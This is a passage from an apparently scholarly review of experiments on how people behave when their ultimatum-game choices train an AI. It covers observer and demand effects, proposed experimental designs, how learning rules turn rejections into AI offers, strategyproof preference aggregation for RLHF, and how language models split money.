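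For half of the participants, the Teacher usually rejected only splits that gave the Teacher less than the proposer. For the other half, the Teacher usually rejected any unequal split, including those that favoured the Teacher. Between the first and last phases, rejections of 70-cent offers rose by about 10 percentage points more in the second group than in the first (p = 0.013), and rejections of 90-cent offers rose by about 15 points more (p < 0.001). The second group's fairness ratings for these offers also fell by about one point more than the first group's, on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

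Some participants learned from a stranger's example to reject offers of 90 cents, even though Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that everyone would accept them. A responder who accepts 90 cents ends up 80 cents ahead of the proposer, so she would reject the offer only if β, her dislike of being ahead, were above 1.125, and Fehr and Schmidt rule out values that high.

Zhang and colleagues also compared seven models of how participants learned. In one kind of model, participants learned a separate response to each offer, as a habit. In the model that fitted best, they estimated how much the Teacher disliked being behind and being ahead, the same two quantities as α and β. Participants seem to have learned a general attitude to inequality that they could apply to any split.

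The parallel with AI training is loose because Zhang and colleagues' participants had a Teacher to follow, while people who train an AI are the teachers themselves and receive no feedback. The participants also saw the Teacher's fairness ratings, so they may have been going along with the Teacher's opinion when they gave their own. Rejections of unfavourable offers, the kind that matters in Treiman and colleagues' game, rose in both groups. Both groups had a Teacher who rejected such offers, and without a comparison group that didn't, the rise could partly reflect practice. Zhang and colleagues do cite their own earlier work in which people learned to reject unfavourable offers. All three phases belonged to one task, so the experiment can't show whether the new attitude would last for days or weeks. *eLife*, which published the study, labels the finding "important" and the evidence "incomplete".

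A second session with a different sum could help to distinguish a new sense of fairness from a habit. With $20 to divide, a responder with α = 1 accepts no less than $6.67, so she rejects $5, which she always accepted when the sum was $10. A participant who has only formed a habit of accepting $5 and refusing $2 would still accept $5.

### From bots to people

Behaviour can also outlast its original reason when people go from interacting with a machine to interacting with a person. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) studied this using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other chooses.

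The two experiments had 4,171 participants in the United States. Each person first played ten rounds with a partner described as either a bot or a human. Every partner in this phase was a computer program, so the supposed bots and humans differed only in how they were described. The programs followed one of four strategies: always cooperating, never cooperating, choosing at random, or tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Each person then played with a new partner, who was another participant.

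In the first experiment, with 2,053 people, those who believed they were playing a bot cooperated less. They also cooperated less with the human who came next (odds ratio 0.48, with a 95 percent interval from 0.37 to 0.64). At that ratio, someone who would otherwise cooperate in 60 percent of rounds would cooperate in about 42 percent. People whose first partner had played tit for tat cooperated more with their new partner than people whose first partner had chosen at random, whether they had believed the first partner was a bot or a human.

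Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how cooperative each participant had been in the first ten rounds, and the effect of the bot remained. This suggests that people were doing more than repeating their earlier choices out of habit or consistency. The researchers propose that people feel less empathy when they deal with a bot and that this carries over to the next partner. However, the adjustment is not a clean test, because the description had already affected the choices they adjusted for. In the first experiment, both players in the new pair had also come from the same condition, so one player's reluctance could have increased the other's. The second experiment removed this problem by pairing people regardless of their earlier condition, and the researchers report carry-over across both experiments.

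Ten rounds were enough to change how people treated someone new, with no sign that a habit had to form first. It is therefore less surprising that the change persisted into Treiman and colleagues' second session, and the word "habitual" is harder to justify. But Harrell and Traeger's participants met their new partner later in the same study, whereas Treiman and colleagues' participants came back for a separate session. If the sessions were weeks apart, a passing mood or a brief loss of empathy is unlikely to explain the persistence, and a lasting change in what people consider fair, or a memory of their earlier choices, becomes more plausible.

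## How motives are told apart

Only people in the training condition of the 2023 ultimatum experiments saw a picture of a webcam and read about an AI that learns, and they had more reason than people in the control condition to wonder what the researchers hoped to find. Any of these differences could have led them to reject more unfair offers, even if they didn't care what the AI would do later. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to compare groups that differ in only one respect. The 2023 experiments included few such comparisons, but experiments on other questions give some idea of how much of the increase in rejections each explanation could account for.

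### Being watched

The simplest test would be to show the webcam picture to people who are not training an AI and compare them with people who see no picture. Treiman and colleagues (2023) did not include such a group. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) provide the closest evidence in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*. They studied 427 students at a university in Hefei, China, using the *impunity game*, a variant of the ultimatum game in which a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share but the proposer still keeps the rest.

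Each student picked an envelope containing an offer and the money, usually 2 yuan out of 10, and went into a cubicle to take the money or leave it. Some students were alone there, while others had an experimenter watching them. The instructions told about half of the students that the proposer would learn of their decision, and the rest that the proposer would not. (The proposers did not exist, but the students did not know that.)

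When students expected the proposer never to find out, 31 percent of those who were alone left the 2 yuan in the envelope, compared with 58 percent of those who had an experimenter in the cubicle. The difference is about half a standard deviation, as large as the average training effect on unfair offers in the 2023 experiments. When students expected the proposer to find out, the experimenter's presence made no detectable difference (53 percent alone, 59 percent watched).

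The students also marked on a sheet, for no money, which of nine possible splits they would reject. The table gives the percentages for the offers that correspond to those in the 2023 experiments.

| Offer out of 10 yuan | Proposer not told: alone | Proposer not told: watched | Proposer told: alone | Proposer told: watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| 2 | 36% | 61% | 63% | 66% |
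| 3 | 36% | 53% | 57% | 57% |
| 4 | 16% | 31% | 27% | 34% |
| 5 | 8% | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| 6 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 23% |

When the proposer would not find out about a rejection, the presence of an observer raised the rejection rate by about 20 percentage points for offers of 1 to 3 yuan and by about 10 points for offers of 4 to 6. The effect of training was also larger for unfair offers, so the webcam could have caused that pattern.

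The table also suggests a way to test whether the webcam caused the extra rejections. A participant in the 2023 experiments could imagine a human proposer learning of her rejection, but no person would learn of it when the proposer was an AI. If the webcam was the cause, the extra rejections should be more common with an AI proposer. Treiman and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone can check this without a new experiment.

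A picture of a webcam affects people's generosity much less than a person in the same cubicle does. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 effects from 117 papers on whether people are more generous or helpful when others can see what they do. Cues that only suggested an observer had a correlation of 0.10 with generous or helpful behaviour, equivalent to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups. An onlooker who took no part in the study had an effect of about 0.75 standard deviations. Effects outside the laboratory averaged only about 0.15.

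Pictures of eyes may have even less effect online. Saunders, Taylor and Atkinson (*No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations*, 2016) gave 1,535 people an 80-cent bonus and invited them to donate some of it to UNICEF while looking at one of 34 images. None of the faces or eyes significantly changed donations, although with 100 to 179 people per condition, the study would usually have missed an effect size of 0.2. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, 2021) also failed to replicate the earlier positive results. However, rejecting an offer is more like punishing than donating, and *"Watching Eyes" Triggers Third-Party Punishment* reports that pictures of eyes made onlookers more willing to punish.

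An effect of 0.2 would explain less than half of the average training effect, but more than half of the 0.36 in Experiment 1. The webcam could also have had a larger effect than a picture of eyes if some participants thought their own camera was recording them.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants often try to work out an experiment's purpose, and some then behave as they think the researchers want. Someone who reads in all 24 rounds that her responses train an AI may conclude that she ought to teach it something, most obviously to reject unfair offers.

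de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, devised a way to limit how much of a result such guesses can explain. They tell some participants that they expect people to do more of something than usual, and tell others that they expect less. If these hints influence people more than their own guesses do, then the choice a person would make without any guessing lies between the choices that the two hints produce.

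The researchers tried this with about 19,000 people online in 11 tasks, including both roles in the ultimatum game. The hints shifted choices by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and by 0.29 in the most sensitive task. When the researchers instead said that participants would be doing them a favour, the average shift rose to 0.6.

To apply these figures to AI training, suppose the training effect is 0.5 standard deviations and that hints to reject more or fewer offers pull choices 0.13 apart in each condition. The most cautious estimate compares people in the training condition who got the hint to reject fewer offers with people in the control condition who got the hint to reject more. That estimate would be 0.37. If the hints pulled choices 0.6 apart, it would be −0.1, and the whole effect could come from a wish to please.

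The caption "Offer used to train AI" does not indicate which response the researchers want, so it is probably closer to the mild hint than to the request for a favour. But participants saw it repeatedly next to a camera, and de Quidt and colleagues note that people who feel monitored may try harder to please. Measuring how much this matters would require an experiment that adds such hints to both conditions.

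### An AI partner and an AI that learns

People may treat an AI differently from a person even when it learns nothing from them. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the money. In the ultimatum game, responders demanded at least 4.17 out of 10 when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a person did. The difference is statistically significant but is only about 0.03 standard deviations. Proposers changed more, offering 4.53 when ChatGPT would respond and 4.81 when a person would.

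*Money talks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2014) found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. Its 28 participants played in a brain scanner and rejected 60 percent of unfair offers from people but only 34 percent of those from a computer. The computer's offers were supposedly random, so participants had no one to blame for them, whereas ChatGPT was acting for a person who stood to gain. People's reaction to a machine therefore seems to depend on whether they think a person benefits from what it does.

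Neither result can explain the training effect directly, because both conditions in the 2023 experiments had an AI proposer in half of the rounds. A general reaction to AI partners would affect both and cancel out. Hearing about training might still have made people judge the AI's offers more harshly. If so, the training effect should be weaker or absent when the proposer is human, and the online data could also show whether it is.

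### Anger without an audience

People might reject unfair offers simply to express their anger. In the impunity game, rejection costs the proposer nothing, so it neither punishes anyone nor makes the outcome more equal. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30 to 40 percent of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection. Ma and colleagues objected that the responders may have thought the experimenters could see their choices, but 31 percent left the money even in complete privacy, which supports the original finding.

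Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues found far fewer such rejections in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023). They held ten sessions with 14 to 18 people each. Real proposers chose between an even split and one that gave the responder 20 percent. Proposers did not know which game the responder was playing, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

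The same responders rejected fewer unfair offers in the impunity game but said they felt angrier about them. Facial sensors also showed that people who frowned more at an offer were no more likely to reject it. Buskens and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments found more rejections partly because participants doubted that the proposers, or the effects on them, were real. Repetition may also matter, since each student in Hefei made one paid decision, while these responders played 24 rounds of each game.

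Anger can explain extra rejections in the training condition only if the announcement made people angrier or readier to act on their anger. The impunity game could help to test this. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who rejects x dollars out of 10 falls further behind, because the proposer keeps 10 − x. If S is the value she places on the lesson that a rejection teaches an AI, she accepts when

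x − α(10 − 2x) ≥ S − α(10 − x),

which simplifies to

x ≥ S / (1 + α).

In an impunity game with no AI, S is zero and the responder accepts every offer, however much she dislikes inequality. If an announcement about training only made her think harder about fairness, α would rise, but her minimum acceptable offer would stay at zero. In the ultimatum game, either a higher α or a higher S would raise her minimum. Extra rejections in an impunity game would therefore be good evidence that people value the lesson itself, provided that the announcement did not also make them angrier.

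In an impunity game, the proposer keeps its money even after a rejection, so it gains nothing by offering more. A test using this game would therefore need an AI that is learning for later ordinary games. The offers would also have to be small. With α = 0.5, a responder rejects $1 only if S is above $1.50, so a test that started at 10 cents would detect much weaker motives. The 2023 experiments did not include an impunity game.

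### What people think the AI will learn

Treiman and colleagues did not state their AI's learning rule. They point out that the AI could have learned to earn as much as possible for itself, to leave participants with as little as possible, or to make fair offers. They expect people to reject more offers when told that the AI pursues its own earnings than when told that it tries to match what people consider fair. Testing this would require two training groups that read different learning rules, and an AI that actually follows the rule each group reads. Klockmann and colleagues explained a real rule, but used the same one for every group in their experiments.

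An even more useful comparison would be between a group told that the AI learns which offers people reject and a group told that it learns only how long people take to read an offer. Both groups would see the webcam, train an AI and meet it later, but only the first could make it fairer by rejecting offers. If both groups rejected offers equally often, and more often than the control group, a wish to teach the AI fairness could hardly be the reason.

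Some participants may doubt that the researchers are training an AI. This doubt lowers p and can hide an effect, but it cannot produce extra rejections. It could still distort a comparison between people who train an AI for themselves and people who train one for others if one group finds its instructions harder to believe.

Researchers could reduce doubt by showing a random half of the participants the offers an AI made after it was trained on an earlier person's choices. If these participants rejected more unfair offers than the rest, doubt had probably been weakening the effect. But the demonstration would also make the learning rule easier to understand, so researchers would have to ask participants separately whether they believed the rule and whether they understood it.

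### Stakes of a few cents

People may have trained the AI to be fair only because doing so cost them so little. Very high stakes make rejections rarer, as in the experiment in Northeast India. Treiman and colleagues cite *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* by Andersen and colleagues (2011) for this finding. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants rejected 56 percent of unfair offers of 4 to 6 yuan, but 38 percent when the sums were 100 times larger (400 to 600 yuan, or about $64 to $96).

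Testing whether high stakes also reduce the extra rejections due to training requires a training group and a control group at each level of stakes. The 2023 experiments had only one level.

The result would also depend on which stakes the researchers raised. Suppose a responder with α = 0.5 values the lesson from one rejection at one real cent. In the 2023 experiments, a game dollar was worth about a fifth of a cent before the draw, so her S would be $4.80 in game money and her minimum acceptable offer $4.90. If the researchers paid out the full amount of the drawn round instead of 5 percent, a game dollar would be worth 20 times as much. Her S would drop to 24 cents and her minimum to $2.62, so she would no longer reject an offer of $3.

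If the follow-up also paid 20 times as much, the lesson could be worth 20 cents to her, and her minimum would stay at $4.90. An experiment that raised both payments might therefore find no change, even among people who weigh the cost carefully. To find out whether people teach an AI only when it is cheap, researchers should raise the pay only in the first session.

### Choosing what to measure

Acceptance rates for each offer come from decisions people make one at a time, much as they would outside an experiment. The rates show at which offers behaviour changes, but they miss small changes in the lowest offer people will accept and cannot separate a higher S from a higher α.

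Asking people for their minimum acceptable offer in steps of 10 cents would pick up those small changes. A large sample also helps. Dvorak and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale of 10 partly because about 1,900 people answered for both kinds of proposer.

A person's minimum acceptable offer doesn't show whether they would also reject an offer for being too generous. In the Hefei study, between 26 and 43 percent of students said they would reject 9 yuan out of 10. Those answers were hypothetical, but a single minimum would have hidden them. A minimum also has the same weakness as acceptance rates in separating S from α.

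Asking participants to put a price on changing the AI would separate the motives better. After the last round, researchers could give them a list of choices, such as leaving their responses out of the training and receiving 5 cents, or having them included and receiving nothing. The amount would vary from line to line, and the researchers would carry out one line at random, so participants would have no reason to misstate their preferences. Because the splits are settled by then, dislike of an unequal split in an earlier round can't affect the answer, but the value of changing the AI can. The yes-or-no choice that some participants had in *Opting In?* does not show how much changing the AI was worth to them.

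The sums on the list would have to suit the stakes. With S = $1 for each rejection, 12 rejections were worth only 2.5 cents in the 2023 experiments, so a list in whole dollars would put nearly everyone at zero. Some people would also pay to keep their responses out of any dataset for privacy. Asking a comparison group the same question about a use other than AI training would show how common this is. Asking people about paying to train an AI may make them think they should, so the question should come after the game.

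Participants' statements can show whether they were thinking about the AI. Dvorak and colleagues had people write a short reason after each decision they made themselves, and a training experiment could easily add this step. Researchers could also ask people how likely they think it is that their choices will change the AI, to get a rough value for p. But people may adopt a belief afterwards to justify what they did. Buskens and colleagues' responders were angriest in the game where they rejected offers least often, so even a sincere report of a feeling does not show that the feeling caused the choice.

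Response times are the least useful of these measures. In the 2023 experiments, participants had to wait two seconds before answering. Wei and colleagues' students needed about that long to decide, so many participants may have decided before they could press a key. Without the delay, response times could show whether training makes people decide more slowly, but not what they were thinking about.

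### A stronger design

An experiment with six groups could separate most of these explanations.

| Group | Webcam picture | AI learns from responses | Who will meet the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | No | No | – |
| Watched control | Yes | No | – |
| Training for nobody | Yes | Yes | Nobody, because the researchers delete it |
| Training for self | Yes | Yes | The participant |
| Training for others | Yes | Yes | One stranger |
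| Training for both | Yes | Yes | The participant and one stranger |

The caption under the webcam would read "Response recorded" in every group that sees it. Comparing the two control groups would measure the effect of feeling watched. Comparing the watched control group with the group that trains an AI for nobody would measure the effect of merely hearing about AI training, which may make people think about fairness or guess at the researchers' aims. A further increase among people who train an AI for one stranger would be the best available evidence of a prosocial motive, and an increase among those who train one for themselves would point to a strategic motive.

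Each participant would train her own AI, so p would be close to 1 for anyone who believed the instructions. In each of several rounds, she would state the minimum offer she would accept, in steps of 10 cents, knowing that the AI would later offer exactly her average minimum. The researchers would really build this AI and use it at the follow-up. It would be very simple, but participants would not have to guess what their answers teach it.

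Because the stranger and the participant would gain equally from a better offer, the experiment could also estimate w, the weight people give to someone else's dollar relative to their own. If training for self raised the average minimum by 60 cents over training for nobody, and training for others raised it by 30 cents, w would be about one half.

Half of each group would play for 5 percent of one round, as in 2023, and the other half for the full amount. Pay at the follow-up would be the same for everyone. People who respond to the price of teaching the AI should raise their minimums much less when the stakes are higher.

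The sample would have to be much larger than in 2023, when the groups had between 101 and 127 people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For d = 0.2, this is about 390. A claim that two groups behave alike needs a different test, which asks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. If there is truly no difference, researchers need about 430 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that it lies within 0.2 standard deviations of zero.

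With 430 people in each of the 12 combinations of group and stakes level, the experiment would need 5,160 participants and could detect a change of about 0.27 standard deviations in the training effect between low and high stakes. Detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 785 people per combination, because the researchers would be comparing two differences instead of two averages.

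At the 2023 pay rate, a six-minute first session for 5,160 people would cost at most about $14,000 in expected pay, excluding the website's fees and the follow-up. About $9,000 of this would be bonuses at the higher stakes. Researchers with less money could start with three groups at the original stakes: the watched control, training for nobody, and training for others. With 1,290 participants, they could find out whether people pay to make an AI fairer to a stranger or only react to the camera and the mention of training.

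## What an AI would learn from these choices

Extra rejections matter to later players only if they change what the AI does, which depends on its learning rule. Participants in the 2023 experiments had to guess that rule. Two simple rules show how much difference the choice of rule makes. Under both, an AI learns from a group of responders and then makes offers out of $10.

A *copying* AI tries to match what people consider fair. Responders make no offers for it to imitate, so it infers their standard from what they reject. In the simplest version, it offers the average of the lowest amounts that people in the group would accept.

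A *maximising* AI makes whichever offer earns it the most. If A(x) is the share of people who accept x dollars, it chooses the x with the highest value of

(10 − x) × A(x).

### Which rejections change the offer

In this invented example, 55 percent of people accept $3, 85 percent accept $4 and 98 percent accept $5. The maximising AI can expect to earn $7 × 0.55 = $3.85 by offering $3, $6 × 0.85 = $5.10 by offering $4, and $5 × 0.98 = $4.90 by offering $5, so it offers $4.

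The table adds invented rates for the other amounts, along with two ways in which an announcement about training might change them.

| Acceptance rates | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | Copying AI offers | Maximising AI offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% | 98% | 100% | $3.17 | $4 |
| Lower for $1 to $3 | 5% | 15% | 35% | 85% | 98% | 100% | $3.62 | $4 |
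| Lower for $1 to $4 | 5% | 15% | 35% | 75% | 98% | 100% | $3.72 | $5 |

The copying AI's offer is $1 plus the sum of the rejection rates. This is because everyone's minimum is at least $1 when offers are in whole dollars, and each further amount a person rejects raises her minimum by $1.

The maximising AI still offers later players $4 when responders reject more of the unfair offers of $1 to $3, because those offers already earned it less than $4 did. These extra rejections, shown in the second row, cost responders who each see one offer of every amount an average of $1.00 in game money. The further rejections of $4 in the third row cost them only 40 cents on average, but offering $4 then earns the AI an average of $4.50, so it moves to $5. If later players respond at the ordinary rates, their average earnings rise from $3.40 to $4.90 per game.

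Each percentage point of extra rejections adds one cent to the copying AI's offer, whichever amount people reject. Rejections of unfair offers raise its offer by 45 cents, and rejections of $4 offers raise it by another 10 cents.

If a maximising AI already favoured offering $4, learning from Experiment 1 of the 2023 study would not change its offer, because training lowered acceptance only of unfair offers. Learning from Experiment 2, where acceptance of $4 fell too, might raise its offer to $5. The AI's starting offer depends on the ordinary acceptance rates. If 80 percent of people accepted $3, the AI would start by offering $3, and a fall to 70 percent would move it to $4. The money people gave up in Experiment 1 would then have raised the AI's offer too. The online data from Treiman and colleagues would show which case applies.

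With the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, the AI also offers $4, which 90 percent of people accept. It moves to $5 once acceptance of $4 falls below 83 percent. People with α = 1, who make up 30 percent of the population, reject $4 only when S, the value they place on teaching the AI, is above $2. If everyone had an S of $1.90, they would reject many more low offers than usual, but the AI would still offer $4.

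### How much one person can change

With a maximising AI, the number of people who train it also matters. Suppose 100 people each respond to one $4 offer and 85 accept. If three more people reject it, the AI still offers $4, but if four more do, it offers $5. One person's switch to rejecting therefore changes the offer only if exactly three others also switch, but then it raises every later offer by a dollar. With a copying AI, each rejection is certain to raise the offer, but only by a cent.

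An AI that learns from a single person is much easier to influence. A maximising AI offers her $1 if she accepts everything, and $4 if she always rejects $1 to $3 and accepts the rest. Participants who imagined a personal AI therefore had a good reason to reject unfair offers, while those who imagined one AI trained by everybody might have done better to save their rejections for $4.

### From people's choices to a trained system

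No published study appears to have compared an AI trained on the choices of people who knew about the training with one trained on the choices of people who did not. The 2023 paper reports no trained AI. Klockmann and colleagues trained algorithms, but every dictator in their experiments knew about the training. Researchers could make the comparison using the data Treiman and colleagues published, then have new participants play against both AIs.

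Such a test is worth running because an AI can magnify a small change in its training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers gave that response for 65 percent of new groups.

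The researchers then varied how noisy the answers were. When they trained the network on correct answers with 3 percent switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When the answers were random, with 53 percent "more sad", the network labeled every group "more sad", since the more common answer is always the best guess when the faces give no clue.

The same could happen with an AI that learns to respond to offers. If 55 percent of people accept $3 and the AI always gives the more common response, it accepts every $3 offer. If training the AI lowers people's acceptance rate to 45 percent, it rejects every one. A 10-point shift in people's choices then reverses the AI's response to $3 offers, although the same shift would not affect a maximising proposer in the invented example.

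The AI's behaviour can in turn influence people. When Glickman and Sharot showed new participants the network's answers, the share of groups that these participants themselves judged sad rose from 50 to 56 percent. The experiment did not test whether judgements of fairness work the same way, but if they do, people who deal with a fairer AI may come to expect fairer offers.

### Steering a music player

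Outside economic games, the best evidence that people try to influence a learning system comes from music recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024) built an online music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so people's behaviour didn't affect what they heard during the sessions.

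The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, some participants also read that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest read neither statement.

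People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs on average, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent about 18 percent less time on each song. People who read that the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who read that it tracked listening time.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants were not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because some of the behaviour that changed was never mentioned in the instructions. For example, people who expected recommendations used the pause and rewind controls more. Frequent users of music services, who probably had more to gain from good recommendations, also increased their ratings more than occasional users (by 4.7 songs compared with 1.5).

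People who expected recommendations did not concentrate on whichever signal they had been told the algorithm tracked, which fits less well with the idea that they were trying to influence it. They rated more songs even when they had read that listening time mattered more. Cen and colleagues suggest that people carry over beliefs about likes from other services. But the promise of personal recommendations may also have made participants more interested in the task, which would lead them to click more even if they had no plan to influence the algorithm.

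The experiment did not measure a sacrifice comparable to rejecting an offer. Rating songs was free and did not affect pay, and everyone's session was the same length. The closest thing to a sacrifice was the shorter listening time, if people cut off songs they were enjoying to rate more of them. But the experiment did not measure enjoyment, and people often like skipping a random song.

In a survey afterwards, some participants described going to more trouble to influence algorithms. They avoided liking songs they enjoyed so they wouldn't get too many similar ones, or left a playlist running for a day or two to change their recommendations. About 47 percent reported adapting their behaviour to influence algorithms on the services they use, but ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied widely across ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

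A company that learns from likes may misread them. Cen and colleagues give the example of a service that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes. The service may conclude that people enjoy the new recommendations, when they enjoy them less and are clicking more to get different ones.

### Correcting the data

A designer who knows how much an announcement changes people's choices can try to correct for it. In the invented example, a control group would show that the announcement lowers acceptance of $4 by 10 percentage points. Adding those points back would return the maximising AI's offer to $4. But a control group is hard to find once everyone knows that a service learns from its users.

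*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a different correction. The method estimates the quality of ordinary users' feedback from performance differences between AI models, then filters the feedback or gives some of it less weight. It is probably more useful against careless answers than against deliberate steering, because someone who wants to change an AI may answer carefully and consistently.

Any correction can also discard a preference that people gave up money to express. If participants rejected $4 because they wanted the AI to offer $5, a designer who restores the $4 offer treats their preference as an error. If they rejected it because a picture of a webcam made them uneasy, the correction is justified. Designers would need to know the motive, which existing experiments have not established. People who learned that designers were discounting their rejections might reject even more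 offers to compensate.

### Saying nothing about training

Designers could instead train the AI on people's choices without telling them. Those choices would be closer to ordinary behaviour, but people would not have consented to this use, and they might guess that it was happening. In the music experiment, participants who were told nothing about the algorithm still rated more songs than those who were told that it tracked listening time, which suggests that the uninformed participants already assumed their ratings would affect the algorithm.

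Judging by *Opting In?*, a consent form that few people read would leave most choices unchanged, but only because it had failed to inform people. It would be more honest to let people choose first, then tell them what the designer wants to do with their choices and let them refuse. But those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people who have been asked once will expect it the next time. Asking afterwards also gives people no chance to influence the AI on purpose, which some may value.

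### Making honesty the best strategy

Many developers train language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats these people as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their choices. Hiding the method would raise the problem of consent again, so several researchers have looked for *strategyproof* methods, in which people gain nothing by misleading the developer even if they understand how the method works.

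Suppose five people tell an AI proposer what it should offer, and their honest answers are $3, $3.50, $4, $4.50 and $5. If the AI offers the average, it offers $4, and the person who wants $5 can get exactly that by answering $10. If the AI offers the median, she gains nothing by exaggerating, because the middle answer is still $4. She could change the median only by answering below $4, which would move the offer further from what she wants.

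The problem is harder when an AI has many features to adjust. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, a single dishonest person can make the result of one existing method almost worthless to the group. She can do this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

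They also prove that any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that nobody can manipulate, can do k times worse than the best possible AI for a group of k people. With ten people, it may deliver only a tenth of the achievable benefit. The proof builds on a classic theorem about voting. Strategyproof methods have to follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and either can turn out badly for most of the group.

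To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for a method that is nearly strategyproof. It estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the AI's behaviour, and chooses the behaviour that holds up best if the estimates are wrong. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more data. The guarantee requires that the AI can vary each feature independently, which may not hold in practice. This assumption is mild for an AI that only has to choose the size of an offer.

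Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine two simpler methods. In the first, people vote separately on each decision that the AI will face, and only the direction of a vote counts, so exaggerating has no effect. In the second, the developer picks one person at random and has the AI follow her preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer has no effect unless she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the developer can already read people's preferences from their reports, and estimating those preferences from noisy choices is a separate problem.

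Other researchers propose paying people for truthful answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who misreport their preferences to gain lasting influence or more pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical.

All of these methods protect against people misstating what they want the AI to do, but they don't make people behave as they would without an AI. Someone who would accept $4 in an ordinary game but wants AI systems to offer $5 has no reason to hide that wish from a strategyproof method. For the designer of an AI proposer, asking people directly what the AI should offer is therefore simpler than inferring it from rounds in which they also have money at stake. The objection is that a direct answer doesn't show that a person would give up money for a fairer AI, as rejecting an offer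 does.

People may also answer more selfishly when their influence is small, as Klockmann and colleagues' dictators did, even if they have nothing to gain by lying. Picking one person out of 100 at random gives each person's answer only a 1 percent chance of counting, which could have the same effect.

### How current language models split money

Language models can play the ultimatum game without learning from anyone's choices in it. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to propose splits of sums from $10 to $10,000 and name the smallest share they would accept. They repeated each question about 50 times and varied whether the model acted for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a human or an AI. The table gives the averages.

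| Model | Share offered | Minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The averages combine situations with very different results. Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92 percent of $10 when it acted for itself, but about 20 percent when it advised a person.

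None of these models behaves like the maximising AI. GPT-5 mini comes closest to the textbook prediction, since its answers assumed that a rational responder accepts any offer. But at the acceptance rates in the invented example, offering $1 earns $1.35 on average, while offering $4 earns $5.10. Answers from the most generous models often gave avoiding rejection as the reason, and one from Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9. But 98 percent of people in the example already accept $5, so offering more barely reduces the risk of rejection.

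Araujo and Uhlig calculate that the models gave up much of the money they could have earned. Their benchmark assumes that humans accept any offer of at least 25 percent, so a proposer can keep at most 75 percent. By that standard, a proposer who offers 40 percent gives up a fifth of its possible earnings, even though $4 out of $10 is the most profitable offer in the invented example. The calculation therefore overstates the loss for models that sensibly allow for rejection, but not for those that offer more than half.

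Most of these models are small enough to run on a laptop, and the chatbots people ordinarily use behave less oddly. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five of these chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their average offers ranged from 30 to 47 percent, close to what people offer. All five offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was human.

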